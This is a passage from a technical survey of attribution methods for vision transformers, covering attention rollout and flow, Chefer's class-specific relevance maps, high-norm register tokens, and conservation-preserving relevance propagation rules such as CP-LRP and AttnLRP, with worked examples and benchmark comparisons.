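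*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attention rollout to the image encoder of Gemma 3, a model that processes images and text, but only over the last K layers. If K is smaller than the total number of layers, rollout traces attention back to tokens that the earlier layers have already mixed, so a position in the grid no longer corresponds to one image patch.

### Attention flow

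Attention flow uses the same matrices A but treats each entry as a capacity, the maximum flow through that connection. The flow into each intermediate token must equal the flow out of it. A patch's score is the largest flow that can pass between it and the final class token.

A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest connection, so one takes the minimum of the weights instead of their product. For the three tokens, this gives

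P: min(0.55, 0.2) + min(0.4, 0.5) + min(0.05, 0) = 0.60

Q: min(0.55, 0.2) + min(0.4, 0.5) + min(0.05, 1) = 0.65

With two layers, the paths to one patch share no connections, so their flows can be added. In deeper networks the paths overlap, and finding the maximum flow requires an algorithm.

The two scores add up to 1.25 because each patch's score is calculated separately, with the full capacity of the network available each time. A flow score is therefore an upper limit on how much could pass, whereas a rollout score is a share of a fixed total. In Abnar and Zuidema's examples, flow spread the scores more evenly over the most attended words than rollout, which concentrated them on fewer words.

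With d layers and n tokens, computation grows as d n² for rollout and d² n⁴ for flow. For 12 layers and 197 tokens, that is about 466,000 and 217 billion. The rollout figure is for one row of the matrix, which is enough for a heatmap. Both figures leave out constant factors, so they aren't running times, but flow is clearly much harder to apply to images.

In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) needed 1.4 to 2.1 seconds to compute the flows for one short sentence in GPT-2, a 12-layer language model. They suggest merging layers or grouping tokens when the calculation takes too long, though this makes the result less exact.

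### Whether attention flows are Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argue that attention flow has a theoretical advantage over rollout and raw attention. They claim to prove that the flows of tokens in the same layer are Shapley values, and that rollout scores and raw weights can't be. The Shapley values are defined for a game in which the players are the tokens of one layer and a group's payoff is the total flow through its members.

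Their proof relies on tokens in the same layer having no connections to each other. Blocking one token should then leave the flow through the others unchanged. Each token would add the same amount to any group it joins, so its average contribution over all orders of joining would equal its own flow.

Metzger and colleagues object that tokens in the same layer can still share limited capacity elsewhere in the network. In the three-token example, P alone can receive 0.60 and Q alone 0.65, but together they can receive only 0.85, because both depend on the same connection of capacity 0.4 between the final class token and the middle token P. Q adds 0.65 if it joins first and 0.25 if it joins after P. Averaging over both orders gives Shapley values of 0.40 for P and 0.45 for Q, well below their flow scores.

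Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof contains a possible answer. They compute the flow once for the whole network instead of recomputing it for each group, so blocking P does leave Q's flow unchanged. But Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, point out that a network can have many maximum flows, and often does in practice. In the example, the total is 0.85 whether the shared 0.4 goes to P, to Q or partly to each, so P's score can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, depending on which solution the algorithm returns.

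Both teams propose a fix. Metzger and colleagues compute a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema did, and define the payoff of a set of tokens as the sum of their flows. The flows are then Shapley values, but Metzger and colleagues call this result trivial because it holds whenever a set's payoff is the sum of fixed individual amounts.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht instead add a penalty that rises without limit as the flow through a connection approaches zero or its full capacity. This makes the solution unique. Their payoff is again a sum of individual flows, so the Shapley property is just as trivial. They tested the method only on text classifiers, where the variant that multiplied attention by its gradients usually did best.

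The payoff in all of these versions is an amount of flow, so none of them divides up a class's logit or probability. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compute capacities from gradients, so their capacities depend on the model's output, but the scores still add up to the total flow and not to that output. The completeness of integrated gradients is a stronger property for explaining a label.

### The tests of 2020

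Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on text. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the correct answer depends on "key", not "cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time.

They then replaced one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlations between these changes and the attention scores were:

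| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow agree with word removal far better than raw attention does. But raw attention from the first layer does almost as well, at 0.69, without combining any layers. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using raw attention from the last layer, but weaker evidence that tracing attention through the whole network is necessary.

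The drop in first-layer correlation from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout is also odd. In that layer, rollout only adds the identity matrix to raw attention, which can change the rank of the class token's own entry but not how the words rank against each other. The drop must therefore come from that entry, which an image heatmap leaves out. So the correlations may not apply to heatmaps, even if a vision transformer behaves in the same way.

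The methods differed less in their correlation with input gradients, which at the last layer was 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. On DistilBERT, a pretrained language model adapted to classify sentiment, the correlations were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. These averages cover 100 sentences with standard deviations of about 0.2, so the differences are too small to favour any method. Gradients are also a doubtful standard because of how they behave in saturated networks.

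Abnar and Zuidema considered attention flow more reliable than rollout. In one sentence where BERT, a larger language model, had to choose between "his" and "her", only flow matched the model's choice. They also warned that both methods rest on many simplifying assumptions.

### What the attention matrices leave out

Rollout and flow stop at the final class token, before the last layer of weights turns it into logits, so they give the same map for every class. Chefer and colleagues later weighted attention by the gradient of a class score, which makes the map depend on the class.

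Attention weights are never negative, so neither are the scores that rollout and flow derive from them. A patch that lowers the "tiger cat" logit gets a positive score, just like a patch that raises it. In an example from Metzger and colleagues, RoBERTa, a language model adapted to classify sentiment, labelled "John is a good killer" negative with a probability of 0.89. Adding a smiling emoji changed the label to positive, with a probability of 0.59, but "killer" still had the highest flow of any word and the emoji had little. The highest flow therefore went to a word that probably counted against the positive label. Some individual heads sent all their flow to the emoji, but averaging over heads concealed this.

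Rollout also counts an attention weight in full even when the value vector behind it is close to zero. Between attention steps, the feed-forward layers can amplify or erase part of a token's content, but rollout is computed as if they left it unchanged. *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads through a network, not as a faithful attribution of the prediction.

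Finally, both methods need attention matrices that connect the whole image, which Swin lacks. Jia and colleagues therefore used Grad-CAM for Swin instead of rollout.

### Why the rows become identical

Multiplying many attention matrices tends to make all rows of the result alike. Each row of the product A_l R_{l−1} is a weighted average of the rows of R_{l−1}. Because softmax gives every token some positive weight, these averages are always at least slightly closer together than the rows they come from.

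Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

κ(R) = ½ max_{i,k} Σ_j |R_ij − R_kj|

The coefficient is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows have no weight in common. In transformers trained to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement, it fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while prediction accuracy hardly changed.

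These values nearly halve with each layer. The formula A = 0.5W + 0.5I halves them exactly if all the tokens in a layer have the same attention weights, because the rows of A then differ only in the identity term, 0.5I. After L layers, the coefficient is then 1/2^L, or 0.125 for 3 layers and 0.00000095 for 20. The measured values are 1.4 to 1.8 times as large. Much of the contraction therefore seems to result from rollout's assumption about the residual connection, combined with attention that differs little between tokens.

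Identical rows would give the class token the same heatmap as every other token. Rollout would then avoid relying on the last layer alone, but it would almost ignore that layer's attention, because any weighted average of nearly identical rows gives nearly the same result.

A rollout map can look structured even after its rows have become identical, because the row they share can be uneven. In the trained models, this shared row differed from a uniform one by 0.13 to 0.16, summed over all measurements, compared with 0.018 in untrained models. On average, rollout and expected gradients shared 50 to 78% of their top six measurements, but their full rankings were almost uncorrelated.

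Biccari and colleagues didn't study images, and their bound doesn't guarantee that the rows merge in every network. Tokens that attend almost entirely to themselves keep distinct rows. Some heads in the lower layers of vision transformers have short-range attention, which could slow the merging.

### Bright spots in the background

Attention maps from many vision transformers contain isolated bright spots in empty areas such as a plain wall. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced these spots to tokens whose vectors have unusually high norms, or lengths. In the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, 2.37% of tokens had a norm above 150, while most were below 100. The high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, mainly at patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours.

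Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to test what information individual tokens contain. The models predicted a token's position in the image with 41.7% accuracy from ordinary tokens and 22.8% from high-norm tokens. They identified the type of aircraft in a photograph from one token with 17.1% accuracy for ordinary tokens and 79.1% for high-norm ones. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, at 65.8% and 69.0%. Darcet and colleagues propose that the network learns to reuse the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

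This breaks the assumption behind rollout's identity matrix, which is that a token keeps half of its own content at every layer. If the class token attends strongly to a high-norm token at a patch of wall, rollout assigns part of that weight to the wall, even though the information stored in that token may have come from the cat. The studies of these tokens examine attention in single layers, not rollout, but rollout multiplies the same weights.

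Darcet and colleagues removed the spots by adding registers, extra tokens that contain no pixel data and that the network discards at the end. When they retrained three kinds of vision transformer with registers, the high-norm tokens disappeared from the image, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. A single register was enough to clear the visible spots.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's attention maps, but found that other parts of the account don't hold for all models. High-norm tokens also occur in some small models, and their origin is still unclear. In the second-largest DINOv2 model, a patch dominated the attention map without having a high norm, so checking for high-norm tokens is not a reliable way to find misleading spots.

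*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) showed that the location of the spots can be arbitrary. In OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with text, fewer than ten neurons in one feed-forward layer seemed to produce the high-norm tokens. Jiang and colleagues could move the spots to any patch, or arrange them in a heart shape, by changing where these neurons were active. They also moved the spots to an extra token outside the image, without retraining the network, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%. A bright spot on a wall is therefore poor evidence that the label depends on the wall.

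The information in these tokens still matters. When Jiang and colleagues switched the neurons off instead of moving their activity, accuracy fell by about 20%. This complicates a claim in *DEX-AR* (2026), a paper on explaining vision-language models, that such tokens have negligible gradients and so don't drive the choice of a particular word. A negligible gradient means a small change to the token would barely affect the word, but removing the token might still change it.

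## Chefer's class-specific relevance maps for transformers

Chefer and colleagues made attention rollout class-specific by changing the entries of the matrices it multiplies together, one per layer. Each entry combines a gradient with a share of the class score, and layer-wise relevance propagation determines that share.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the classifier's output f(x) as a quantity of relevance that moves backwards from the output to the pixels. Suppose unit i has activation x_i and feeds unit j in the next layer through a weight w_ij. It contributes z_ij = x_i w_ij to unit j, and the basic rule gives it the same proportion of unit j's relevance:

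R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) R_j, with z_j = Σ_i z_ij

Unit i adds up what it receives from all the units it feeds. Since the proportions for each unit j sum to one, the total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation:

f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i = … = Σ_p R_p

If unit j also has a constant term, that term absorbs part of the relevance, and conservation is only approximate.

For example, if two units contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with relevance 2, they receive relevances of 3 and −1. The negative value marks evidence against the class.

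Conservation alone doesn't make a map meaningful. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that one could give every pixel an equal share of the score, or give all of it to the first pixel, and the total would still equal the score.

The basic rule also becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.99, the same relevance of 2 splits into 600 and −598. Bach and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to the denominator, which absorbs some relevance, or handling positive and negative contributions separately. Montavon and colleagues derive a version of the latter for networks with ReLUs, called the z⁺ rule:

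R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij⁺ / Σ_k x_k w_kj⁺) R_j, with w⁺ = max(0, w)

Every proportion now lies between 0 and 1, so relevance can't grow without bound, but no pixel can receive negative relevance. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes nothing in the image counts against the class.

### Adapting the rules to a transformer

The z⁺ rule needs activations that are never negative, which ReLUs guarantee. Transformers typically use other functions, such as GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that returns small negative numbers for some inputs. Chefer and colleagues therefore look at the sign of the whole product x_i w_ij, not at the signs of its factors:

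R_i = Σ_j (z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺) R_j, with z_ij⁺ = max(0, x_i w_ij)

Suppose a unit with relevance 1 receives inputs of 2, −0.1 and 1 through weights of 1, −5 and −1. The products are 2, 0.5 and −1. The basic rule assigns relevances of 1.33, 0.33 and −0.67. Setting negative inputs and negative weights to zero gives all the relevance to the first input. The positive-product rule assigns 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The second input gets a share because it raises the unit's value, even though it and its weight are both negative.

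Chefer and colleagues start with a relevance of 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class, so a logit of 4 and a logit of 14 both start with a total relevance of 1. Bach and colleagues instead start with the score itself.

Two operations in a transformer combine inputs that both depend on the image, so relevance has to flow back to both inputs. One is the residual (or skip) connection, which adds two vectors u and v. Splitting the relevance in proportion to u and v conserves the total, but the parts can be huge. If u = 100 and v = −99 in some component, a relevance of 1 becomes 100 for u and −99 for v, and the layers below can magnify these numbers further.

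The other operation is the product of the attention matrix and the value vectors. For a single product o = av, the propagation formula assigns all of o's relevance to a and all of it again to v, because o is proportional to each. A relevance of 1 therefore becomes a total of 2. Chefer and colleagues prove that the total also doubles for a product of matrices, and twelve successive doublings would multiply it by 4,096.

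They correct both problems with one normalisation. Let r be the total relevance that arrives at the operation, and r_u and r_v the totals that the formula gives to the two inputs. The method rescales all the scores in u by a common factor so that their new total is

r |r_u| / (|r_u| + |r_v|)

and does the same for v. For a matrix product, r_u equals r_v, so each input gets half. For the residual connection with 100 and −99, u gets 0.503 and v gets 0.497.

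This rescaling restores conservation and keeps the total for each input between 0 and r, but it reverses the sign of every score in an input whose total is negative. For example, the vector v opposed u and had a relevance of −99, but its relevance is now 0.497.

The bound also applies only to totals. Suppose u = (100, −99.5) and v = (−99, 100.5), and each component receives a relevance of 1. The scores for u are 100 and −99.5, which sum to 0.5, and those for v sum to 1.5. These totals already satisfy the formula, so the normalisation leaves the large scores unchanged.

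### From relevance to a heatmap

For a photograph and a target class, the method takes these steps:

1. Backpropagate the target class's score to get a gradient ∇A for each attention matrix A.
2. Propagate relevance from the target class to get a matrix R_A of relevances for the same attention weights.
3. In each head, multiply ∇A and R_A entry by entry and set negative products to zero.
4. Average the heads in each layer and add the identity matrix.
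5. Multiply the layers' matrices, with later layers on the left.
6. Turn the class-token row into a heatmap, as in rollout.

In symbols, with ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the matrix for layer l and the final product are

Ā_l = I + mean_h (∇A ⊙ R_A)⁺

C = Ā_L Ā_{L−1} ⋯ Ā_1

The identity matrix represents the residual connections, as in rollout, which has the plain average of A in place of the second term.

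The gradient adds information that attention weights lack. The output of attention is O = AV, so the gradient for the weight A_ij is the dot product of value vector j and the gradient of the class score with respect to output i. If the value vector is close to zero, so is the gradient, and a large attention weight no longer makes the patch bright on the map. If the patch's content lowers the "tiger cat" score, the gradient is negative.

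### Tests on ViT-Base

Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on ViT-Base with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. In positive perturbation, they masked the highest-scoring pixels first, so accuracy should fall quickly if the map is good. In negative perturbation, they masked the lowest-scoring pixels first, so accuracy should stay high if the map is good.

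They also compared the maps with hand-drawn object outlines in 4,276 images. They counted every pixel above a map's mean score as part of the object and calculated the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area shared with the true region divided by the area of both together, averaged over the test. All results are percentages:

| Method | Positive perturbation (lower is better) | Negative perturbation (higher is better) | mIoU (higher is better) |
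|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Relevance propagation to the pixels | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |
| Relevance of the last attention matrix | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Chefer's method | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Chefer's method, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| Chefer's method, one early layer only | 27.33 | 37.42 | 39.06 |
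| Chefer's method, attention instead of gradient | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |

Chefer and colleagues describe their method's lead in both perturbation tests as large. Its lead over rollout is 3 points in the positive test but only 1 point in the negative test. Its 6.5-point lead in mIoU is bigger, but that test measures localisation rather than faithfulness.

The Grad-CAM result depends on an unusual adaptation in which Chefer and colleagues used the last layer's attention weights as the feature map, with one channel per head. They report that this worked best of the ways they tried. The version that uses the 768 components of each patch token is a different method.

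The last three rows of the table come from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what they add. The last layer alone scores 18.01 in positive perturbation, which is better than rollout with all 12 layers. Chefer and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage comes from combining relevance with gradients, and that multiplying the layers adds a moderate amount. But rollout beats the last layer alone in negative perturbation, at 53.10 to 52.43. Replacing the gradient with the attention weight worsens the results about as much as dropping the other layers. The negative perturbation score falls to 52.88, slightly below rollout's. The change also removes about 40% of the lead over rollout in positive perturbation and about a third in mIoU. The ablation doesn't test the clipping of negative products or the normalisation.

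### The target-class test

Chefer and colleagues checked whether the maps depend on the class by repeating the perturbation tests with maps for the true class instead of the predicted one. Their method improved from 17.03 to 16.04 in positive perturbation and from 54.16 to 55.04 in negative perturbation. Rollout and raw attention produce the same map for every class, so their scores can't change. Relevance propagation to the pixels can produce different maps for different classes, but its score stayed at 43.49 in the negative test and moved only from 41.94 to 41.93 in the positive one. Starting the relevance at a different class therefore has almost no effect by itself, which suggests that Chefer's method depends on the class mainly through the gradient.

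When the network classifies a photograph correctly, the true class and the predicted class are the same, so their maps are identical. The whole improvement from using the true class must therefore come from misclassified photographs. In these, masking the pixels that favour the wrong label can make the network switch to the right one, which raises accuracy in the positive test, where it is supposed to fall. Masking the evidence for the true class instead avoids this problem.

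The test thus shows that the maps respond usefully to the class, but not that they can separate a cat from a dog in one photograph. The evidence for that is a set of examples with two objects, in which the method highlights a different object for each class. Grad-CAM's maps also changed with the class, but Chefer and colleagues found them less convincing.

### Attention in place of relevance

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped relevance propagation and put the attention weight itself in its place:

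Ā = mean_h (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here Ā doesn't include the identity matrix. The method starts with R = I, before any token has received information from another, and updates R at each layer from the first to the last:

R ← R + ĀR

Because R + ĀR = (I + Ā)R, the updates give the same kind of product as the relevance-based method. For an ordinary vision transformer, the only difference is that the updates use A instead of R_A.

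It makes little difference to the results on ViT-Base:

| Perturbation test | With relevance | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, predicted class | 17.03 | 17.32 |
| Positive, true class | 16.04 | 16.72 |
| Negative, predicted class | 54.16 | 54.61 |
| Negative, true class | 55.04 | 55.67 |

The relevance-based version is slightly better in the positive tests and slightly worse in the negative ones. Chefer and colleagues recommend leaving out relevance propagation because it requires special code for every type of layer, while the simpler rule needs only the attention matrices and their gradients. The positive-product rule and the normalisation, which make up much of the earlier method, therefore contribute almost nothing measurable in these tests.

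### An example with two heads

Suppose the class token in one layer attends to two patches, P and Q, through two heads. Any remaining attention goes to the class token itself. With the simpler rule, the calculation is:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Head 1, gradient | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Head 1, product | −0.35 | 0.02 |
| Head 2, attention | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Head 2, gradient | 0.3 | 0.9 |
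| Head 2, product | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Mean attention | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Mean product, negatives set to zero | 0.015 | 0.28 |

Mean attention, which rollout uses, ranks P above Q because head 1 attends strongly to P. But more attention to P in that head would lower the target class's score, so the gradient there is negative. The weighted rule sets the negative product of gradient and attention to zero, which leaves Q ranked far above P.

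Clipping also hides evidence against the class. Without clipping, the mean product for P is −0.16, so on balance P counts against the class, but clipping gives P a small positive score that a reader would take for weak evidence in favour. A map for "tiger cat" can therefore leave the dog dark but can't show that the dog lowers the score.

### Image-text models and object detectors

The simpler rule also covers models in which one set of tokens attends to another. For a model with text and image tokens, Chefer and colleagues keep four relevance matrices: text to text, image to image, and one in each direction between the two. The matrices within each type start as the identity, and those between types start at zero because no information has crossed yet. When text tokens attend to image tokens, the update multiplies the weighted attention by the relevance each side has already accumulated.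 Before this step, Chefer and colleagues rescale the accumulated part of each row to sum to 1, so that it counts as much as the token's own content.

They tested this with 10,000 questions on LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images. When they removed image regions, the new rules scored 51.10 in positive perturbation and 63.24 in negative, compared with 52.75 and 61.46 for an adaptation of their earlier method. Adding relevance propagation back to the new rules left the positive score at 51.10 and lowered the negative score to 62.41.

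The improvement was larger for DETR, an object detector. Its encoder processes the image, and its decoder has one token for each potential object, so the relevance scores linking each decoder token to the encoder give a separate map for each detected object. Chefer and colleagues turned these maps into object masks for 5,000 photographs. They lowered the required overlap with the true mask from 0.5 to 0.2 and left out small objects. Average precision, a standard detection score, was 13.1 for the new rules, 7.2 for the adapted earlier method and 0.1 for rollout. With a stricter threshold, the new rules were only two to three times better than chance.

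### What the scores measure

The product of an attention weight and its gradient is fairly easy to interpret. It is gradient times input, with the attention weight as the input, so it estimates how much the class score would fall if that weight were set to zero and everything else stayed the same. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) classes the simpler rule as a form of attention times its gradient. The product of relevance and gradient is harder to interpret because relevance is already a share of the score, and multiplying it by a gradient gives a number that is neither a share nor a rate of change.

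Multiplying the layers' matrices makes both versions harder to interpret. The chain rule multiplies local derivatives, each measuring the effect of one layer on the next. In these methods, every gradient already measures the effect on the final score, so a path with two attention steps counts that effect twice.

As a result, the ranking of patches can depend on the scale of the logits. If patch P reaches the class token through one weighted connection of 0.1, and patch Q reaches it through two in successive layers, of 0.2 and 0.25, their scores are 0.1 and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Tripling every logit triples all the gradients but doesn't change how the network ranks the classes for any photograph. P's score becomes 0.3 and Q's becomes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so Q overtakes P.

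The scores also don't add up to the logit. The relevance pass conserves its total of 1, but the method then multiplies by gradients, removes negative products and adds identity matrices, none of which preserves a total. So a patch with a score of 0.28 doesn't add 0.28 to the logit or account for 28% of it. *HiLRP* distinguishes maps that decompose a prediction from maps that only rank pixels, and includes Chefer's relevance-based method among those that conserve relevance on ordinary vision transformers, which is true of its relevance pass but not of its final map. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) and later work changed the propagation rules to make relevance add up more closely.

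### GMAR and later comparisons

*GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) uses gradients only to weight the attention heads. It takes the L1 or L2 norm of the gradients with respect to each head's attention weights and divides it by the sum of the norms over all heads. Rollout then uses the weighted average of the heads instead of the plain average.

In the two-head example, the absolute gradients sum to 0.7 and 1.2, so GMAR gives the heads weights of 0.37 and 0.63. P scores 0.32 and Q scores 0.42, the same order as with Chefer's rule. But GMAR ignores the sign of the gradient. If head 1's gradient for P were −2 instead of −0.5, head 1's attention to P would lower the class score even more, yet the head's weight would rise to 0.65, and P would score 0.49 to Q's 0.28. Chefer's rule would still give P a score of 0.015.

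Jo and colleagues tested GMAR on a ViT-Large they had adapted to Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They measured how the class probability changed as they deleted pixels in order of importance (lower scores are better) and as they inserted them (higher scores are better). The square-root version scored 10.64 for deletion and 12.16 for insertion, compared with 12.17 and 11.97 for rollout. Grad-CAM did better on deletion, at 10.09, and worse on insertion, at 10.75. The comparison didn't include either of Chefer's methods.

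The same researchers later found that GMAR's maps barely depend on the class. In *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, Jo, Jang and Park (2026) compared each method's map for the predicted class with its map for the runner-up. GMAR's class sensitivity rounded to 0.000 on all four sizes of vision transformer they tried, the same as rollout's. On ViT-Base, Chefer's relevance-based method scored 0.027 and the paper's new method scored 0.259.

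The printed formula for this measure is 1 − ρ/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the two maps. This formula can't produce the reported values below 0.5, so they were probably calculated as (1 − ρ)/2. If so, Chefer's maps for the top two classes had a rank correlation of about 0.95. This is surprisingly high for a method designed to be class-specific, but the top two classes are often similar, such as two breeds of dog, and much the same patches may be evidence for both. The correlation also includes background patches that matter to neither class.

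Chefer's method outperformed rollout in deletion and insertion tests on the three smaller networks. On ViT-Large it did worse than rollout, scoring 0.609 against 0.564 on deletion, where lower is better, and 0.632 against 0.694 on insertion, where higher is better. The advantage that Chefer and colleagues found on ViT-Base therefore doesn't carry over to every vision transformer.

Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, criticise the method for treating residual connections with a fixed heuristic. Their alternative, GradSkip, uses gradients and activations to estimate how much relevance should pass through attention and the residual connection in each layer. They tested the methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with ViT-Base. When they replaced pixels with the mean colour, GradSkip scored 0.45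 for insertion minus deletion, and Chefer's relevance-based method scored 0.29, behind six of the ten other methods. Only four methods beat Chefer's at placing the highest score inside the object's box. Each of its maps took 378 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 69 billion for GradSkip.

Researchers still use Chefer-style maps alongside newer methods. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) computes both these maps and plain rollout for bird photographs, to separate the regions a network attends to in general from those that support the prediction of a particular species.

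## Propagation rules that keep relevance summing to the prediction

Chefer's maps rank patches, but their scores don't add up to the logit. Several later methods are designed to make them add up, so that each patch's score is a share of the prediction. The main obstacle is layer normalisation, where gradient-times-input scores sum to zero.

### Why normalisation cancels the score

Suppose a layer N gives the same output when its whole input grows by a factor c, so that N(cx) = N(x) for every positive c. Layer normalisation behaves this way without its small constant ε, because doubling every component also doubles the standard deviation it divides by. A logit f that depends on x only through N(x) then stays the same for every c, so its derivative with respect to c is zero. At c = 1, the chain rule gives

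Σ_i x_i ∂f/∂x_i = 0

The left side is the total of gradient times input. It is zero whether the logit is 4 or 14.

A simpler normalisation, which divides a vector by its length, shows how this happens. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Let the logit be the first output, 0.6. Its gradient is 0.128 for the first input and −0.096 for the second. The second gradient is negative because increasing that input makes the vector longer, which lowers the logit. Multiplying the gradients by the inputs gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero.

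*XAI for Transformers* derives the result with ε included. If σ² is the variance of the input, the fraction of relevance that survives the layer is

ε / (σ² + ε)

With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, about a millionth of the relevance gets through.

By the same argument, if scaling an operation's input by c multiplies its output by cᵏ, gradient times input adds up to k times the output. For linear layers and ReLUs without constant terms, k is 1, so the total equals the output. For a product of two linear functions k is 2, and for normalisation it is 0. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove that products double the total and quotients cancel it, even when the constant terms' share is included. They argue that gradient methods worked well on convolutional networks because those networks contain neither operation.

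Attention combines products with a softmax, so no single k applies. *XAI for Transformers* finds an error term that depends on how strongly the softmax inputs vary together with the token vectors. This term is unlikely to be zero, because the network computes the softmax inputs from those same vectors.

A vision transformer applies a final layer normalisation just before the logits, so the total relevance at the input to that normalisation is practically zero. In the layers below, residual connections bypass the normalisations, so the total can become non-zero again, but it has no fixed relation to the logit.

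### Holding the divisor and the attention weights constant

*XAI for Transformers* removes the problem by treating the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant during the backward pass. In the example with the vector (3, 4), dividing by a constant 5 gives a gradient of 0.2 for the first input and 0 for the second. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives scores of 0.6 and 0, which add up to the logit.

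The method also treats the attention weights as constants. Attention then becomes a linear layer that averages token vectors, and the basic relevance rule applies:

R(x_i) = Σ_j (x_i A_ji / Σ_k x_k A_jk) R(y_j)

Here x_i is an input token, y_j is an output token and A_ji is the attention weight. The software implementation marks the divisor and the weights as constants, then runs ordinary gradient times input. This is usually faster than the unmodified calculation, and never slower, because the backward pass has fewer terms. Later papers call the method CP-LRP.

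All relevance now flows through the value vectors, and none goes to the queries and keys that determined the attention weights. If a patch matters because it directs attention towards the cat's ear, the relevance for doing so goes to the ear instead of the patch.

*XAI for Transformers* used handwritten digits for its image test, dividing them into small regions and feeding them to a graph transformer. Mehri and colleagues tested the method on photographs, using ViT-B and 1,000 ImageNet images. They removed the parts of each image ranked most relevant first and measured the loss of accuracy, so a higher score is better. CP-LRP scored 33.3, compared with 34.4 for plain gradient times input and 26.5 for a random order. Restoring conservation therefore didn't improve the ranking in this test.

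The implementation may be part of the reason. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions applied relevance rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the activation functions in the MLPs. Mehri and colleagues' version of gradient times input uses nearly the same constants and adds a rule for activation functions. It scored 38.6 in the same test.

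### AttnLRP and the softmax

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send relevance through the attention weights as well. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write out the rules. At the product O = AV, the attention weights and the values each get half of the relevance:

R(A_ji) = Σ_p (A_ji V_ip / 2O_jp) R(O_jp)

R(V_ip) = Σ_j (A_ji V_ip / 2O_jp) R(O_jp)

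The relevance of the attention weights then passes back through the softmax. With Z for the numbers that enter it, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

R(Z_ji) = Z_ji (R(A_ji) − A_ji Σ_k R(A_jk))

*AttnLRP* again splits this relevance evenly, this time between the queries and the keys. At layer normalisation, it uses an identity rule, which passes relevance back unchanged. The method needs about as much computation as a single backward pass.

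You et al. describe these rules as conserving relevance locally, but the softmax rule does so only if one also counts the relevance of a constant term in the Taylor expansion, which is not passed to any pixel. Suppose softmax inputs of 1.10 and 0 produce attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and these weights have relevances of 0.2 and 0.3. The rule gives the inputs relevances of −0.19 and 0, so the total falls from 0.5 to −0.19. The input relevances also depend on an arbitrary shift that doesn't affect the attention weights. Adding 1 to both inputs changes their relevances to −0.37 and 0.18.

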